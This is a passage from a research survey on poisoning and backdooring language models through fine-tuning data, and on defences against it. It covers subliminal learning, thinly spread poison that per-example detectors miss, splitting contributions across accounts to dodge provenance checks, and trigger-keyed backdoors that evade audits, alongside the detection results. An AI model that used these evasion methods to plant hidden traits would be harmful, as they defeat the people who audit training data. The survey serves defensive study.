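| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

With about 50 questions per model, each figure has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. None of the four unsupervised methods was clearly better than random removal.

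The classifier's results show that P and Q were not identical. It sorted examples into five classes, clean and the four kinds of poison, with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. This was enough to stop the Stalin attack completely but had no effect on the UK attack. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the attacks, which a real defender would not have.

Rewriting every answer with another model was the most effective of the six main treatments tested on four models. It reduced average success to 36%, compared with 56% after random removal, so much of the preference remained after the rewording.

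#### What the design can show

Most of these training sets were entirely poisoned. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest all need a clean majority to contrast with the poison. In a fully poisoned set, any examples they keep are still poisoned. Their failure was almost certain in advance, so it is weak evidence about how they would do on a set with 5% poison. The word-frequency screen's failure is more informative, because that screen compared the poison with outside data.

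The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as 4,000 and 6,000. This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, and it helps defenders. An attacker would have to supply about 21,000 pairs to make up 40% of a set the size of Alpaca. A defender could also weaken the attack by mixing in clean data, though *Phantom Transfer* points out that this takes a lot of trusted data.

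The researchers also built a backdoored version in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The model trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. This attack survived both the fully informed judge and rewriting, so a large share of clean examples is not enough to make those defences work.

### Subliminal learning

*Phantom Transfer* builds on an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on this data sometimes acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA. It lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B among the models in which researchers have found the effect.

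The effect is easiest to produce when teacher and student start from the same model. *Phantom Transfer* used ordinary instructions instead of numbers, and the preference passed between unrelated models, for example from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that faithful paraphrases of given sentences can carry a teacher's trait. In its tests, the paraphrases contained nothing that a keyword search could detect, and the student picked up the trait even when the sentences contradicted it.

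*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different preferences would have produced different words or numbers. Most of each example is therefore the same as clean data, and the rest looks like an ordinary choice between acceptable alternatives.

#### The log-linear theory

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation. Let s be an instruction that describes a behaviour, such as "You really love owls", and let p and r be the prompt and response in a training pair. The pair's score for that behaviour is

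score = log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p)

The score is positive if the instruction makes the response more likely. Their hypothesis is that one can represent every instruction and every pair by a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, so that

score ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

Here the direction v represents the behaviour, and the vector ψ(p, r) represents the pair. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes on the theory that fine-tuning then moves the model roughly along the sum of all the pairs' vectors. If many of these vectors point very slightly towards v, their sum can point strongly towards it, and the model behaves as if someone had given it the instruction.

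Spreading poison thinly defeats a detector that judges examples one at a time. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero for clean pairs and 0.05 for poisoned ones. A poisoned pair then has a positive score 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a clean pair. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector based on the score catches only 5.5% of poisoned pairs. But training responds to the sum of the scores, which is about 500 for 10,000 poisoned pairs, while the sum for 10,000 clean pairs has a standard deviation of only 100.

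Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory by choosing subsets of real preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Models trained on suitable subsets took on a different persona or replied in a language that the subset did not contain, and the same subset worked on different kinds of model. Only the selection was unusual. Nobody had written or altered any of the examples for the purpose, so reading them would reveal nothing wrong.

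The theory simplifies a good deal by assuming that fine-tuning leaves the vectors for the pairs almost unchanged and that different models have similar vectors. But the experiments support its main prediction, that many weak correlations can add up to a large change in behaviour.

### Records of origin

One way to counter poison that is spread thin is to record who supplied each example. The defender then has information that is not in the examples, so the total variation bound no longer applies.

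Suppose a set of 200,000 examples includes 2,000 from one contributor, all poisoned, with a separation of 0.1. Across the whole set, the evidence nε²χ² is 0.2, or less than half a standard deviation. If the defender tests that contributor's examples separately, n falls to 2,000 but ε rises from 0.01 to 1, so the evidence is 20, or 4.5 standard deviations. Sorting by origin multiplies the evidence by 1/ε for the whole set, in this case 100.

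An attacker could respond by opening 100 accounts and submitting 20 examples from each, which would bring the evidence per account back to 0.2. Honest contributors also differ in subject and style, so a test this sensitive would flag many of them. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining records of where data came from with tests on whole data sets and audits of the trained model, but it does not measure how well the combination works.

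### Tests on whole data sets

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, treat a data set as the product of a hidden instruction and try to recover it. If a known model wrote the responses under some instruction, then with unlimited data no other instruction makes those responses as probable, under mild conditions. Their method, SALVE, looks for it in three steps:

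1. Put a list of adjustable numbers in the place of the model's instructions, and tune them to make the training responses as probable as possible.
2. Ask the model to state its instructions in words, one sentence at a time.
3. Keep the sentences that make the training responses most probable, and extend them.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE 20 times on sets of 10,000 number lists, each set generated by a teacher model that favored one of four animals. In 18 runs, SALVE recovered an instruction containing the right animal. Seven standard instruction-search methods never found the animal, but an earlier method that also prompts the model to put the numbers into words found it in 17 runs. SALVE worked even on sets that had not changed the student model's preferences.

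They also tested preference data they had selected to encourage flattery or harmful behaviour. Another model read each recovered instruction and predicted how training would change the student. For almost every student, at least one of three attempts led to mostly correct predictions. On randomly selected preference data, the success rate was close to zero.

These results are encouraging for a test that needs only the original model and no clean data. But Hu and colleagues built every poisoned set to have a strong hidden effect, and they warn that a single instruction may capture only the most obvious influence on a set. For a company's customer-service data, that instruction might be "You are a polite support agent". The recovered text can also contain made-up content, such as a digression about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery.

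*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a test that takes less compute and can also be run before any training. The defender averages the original model's internal representations over the whole data set, then adds that average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. If an unwanted behaviour appears, training on the data may produce it too. The test questions have to touch on that behaviour to reveal it.

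Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several data sets from one suspect teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on each set and records how the parameters change. The teacher's trait should appear to about the same degree in every change, while skills such as coding should vary from set to set. STIFLE therefore divides the average change by its variance across the sets:

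estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance of the changes. Suppose that three sets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance, 0.0067 for the trait and 6 for the skill, gives the trait the larger value, 150 compared with 0.83.

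The defender then exaggerates the change in that direction and watches what the model starts to talk about. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way and removed them with almost no loss of task performance. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. It also requires several data sets on different subjects from the same teacher, which a defender with one mixed data set does not have.

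### Audits of the trained model

An audit looks for the attack's effect on the model, which the attacker cannot remove without giving up the attack. *Phantom Transfer* tried several audits. In one that put direct questions to models trained to favour Reagan, a judge found that "something is off" in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions were much less effective on the backdoored models, which show little preference until a question mentions Reagan.

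Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a language model the training data and access to the audited model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits for each of eight attacks, including subliminal learning, and for each of five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of attacked-model audits that scored above the threshold.

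| What the auditor could do | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Also summarise all the data, run code and run tailored safety tests | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data gave the auditor ideas about what to test. Egler and colleagues found that reading the data was much less useful on its own against subliminal learning, where the examples show no sign of the harm.

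The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models, which is an FPR of 1%. With a threshold that allowed none, the detection rate fell to 6.2%. Precision would also be low if attacks were rare. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% FPR would raise about 18 false alarms for every attack it found. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

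*Localize-and-Detect*, by Sun and colleagues, works without the training data. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities with the original model's on 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where they differ most. It then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to one of those tasks and in none of the original model's. In the main test, it identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 models. It did better against attacks that worked, identifying 45 of the 53 that planted their content in at least 60% of responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

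The shortlist of three tasks keeps false alarms down, since checking all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But harmless training also changes a model and can push the poisoned task off the list. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of harmless training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100, correct reports for a group of 12 poisoned models fell from eight to at most two. A shortlist of ten tasks restored the number to eight. The method also has trouble with varied content, because there may be no single phrase that reaches 60%.

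In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test whether a defender can recover a backdoor's trigger from the model alone, knowing only what kind of behaviour to look for. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. A simple search recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

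However, Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but searching for longer triggers this way is impractical. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million ordered pairs, and one trigger in the study was four words long.
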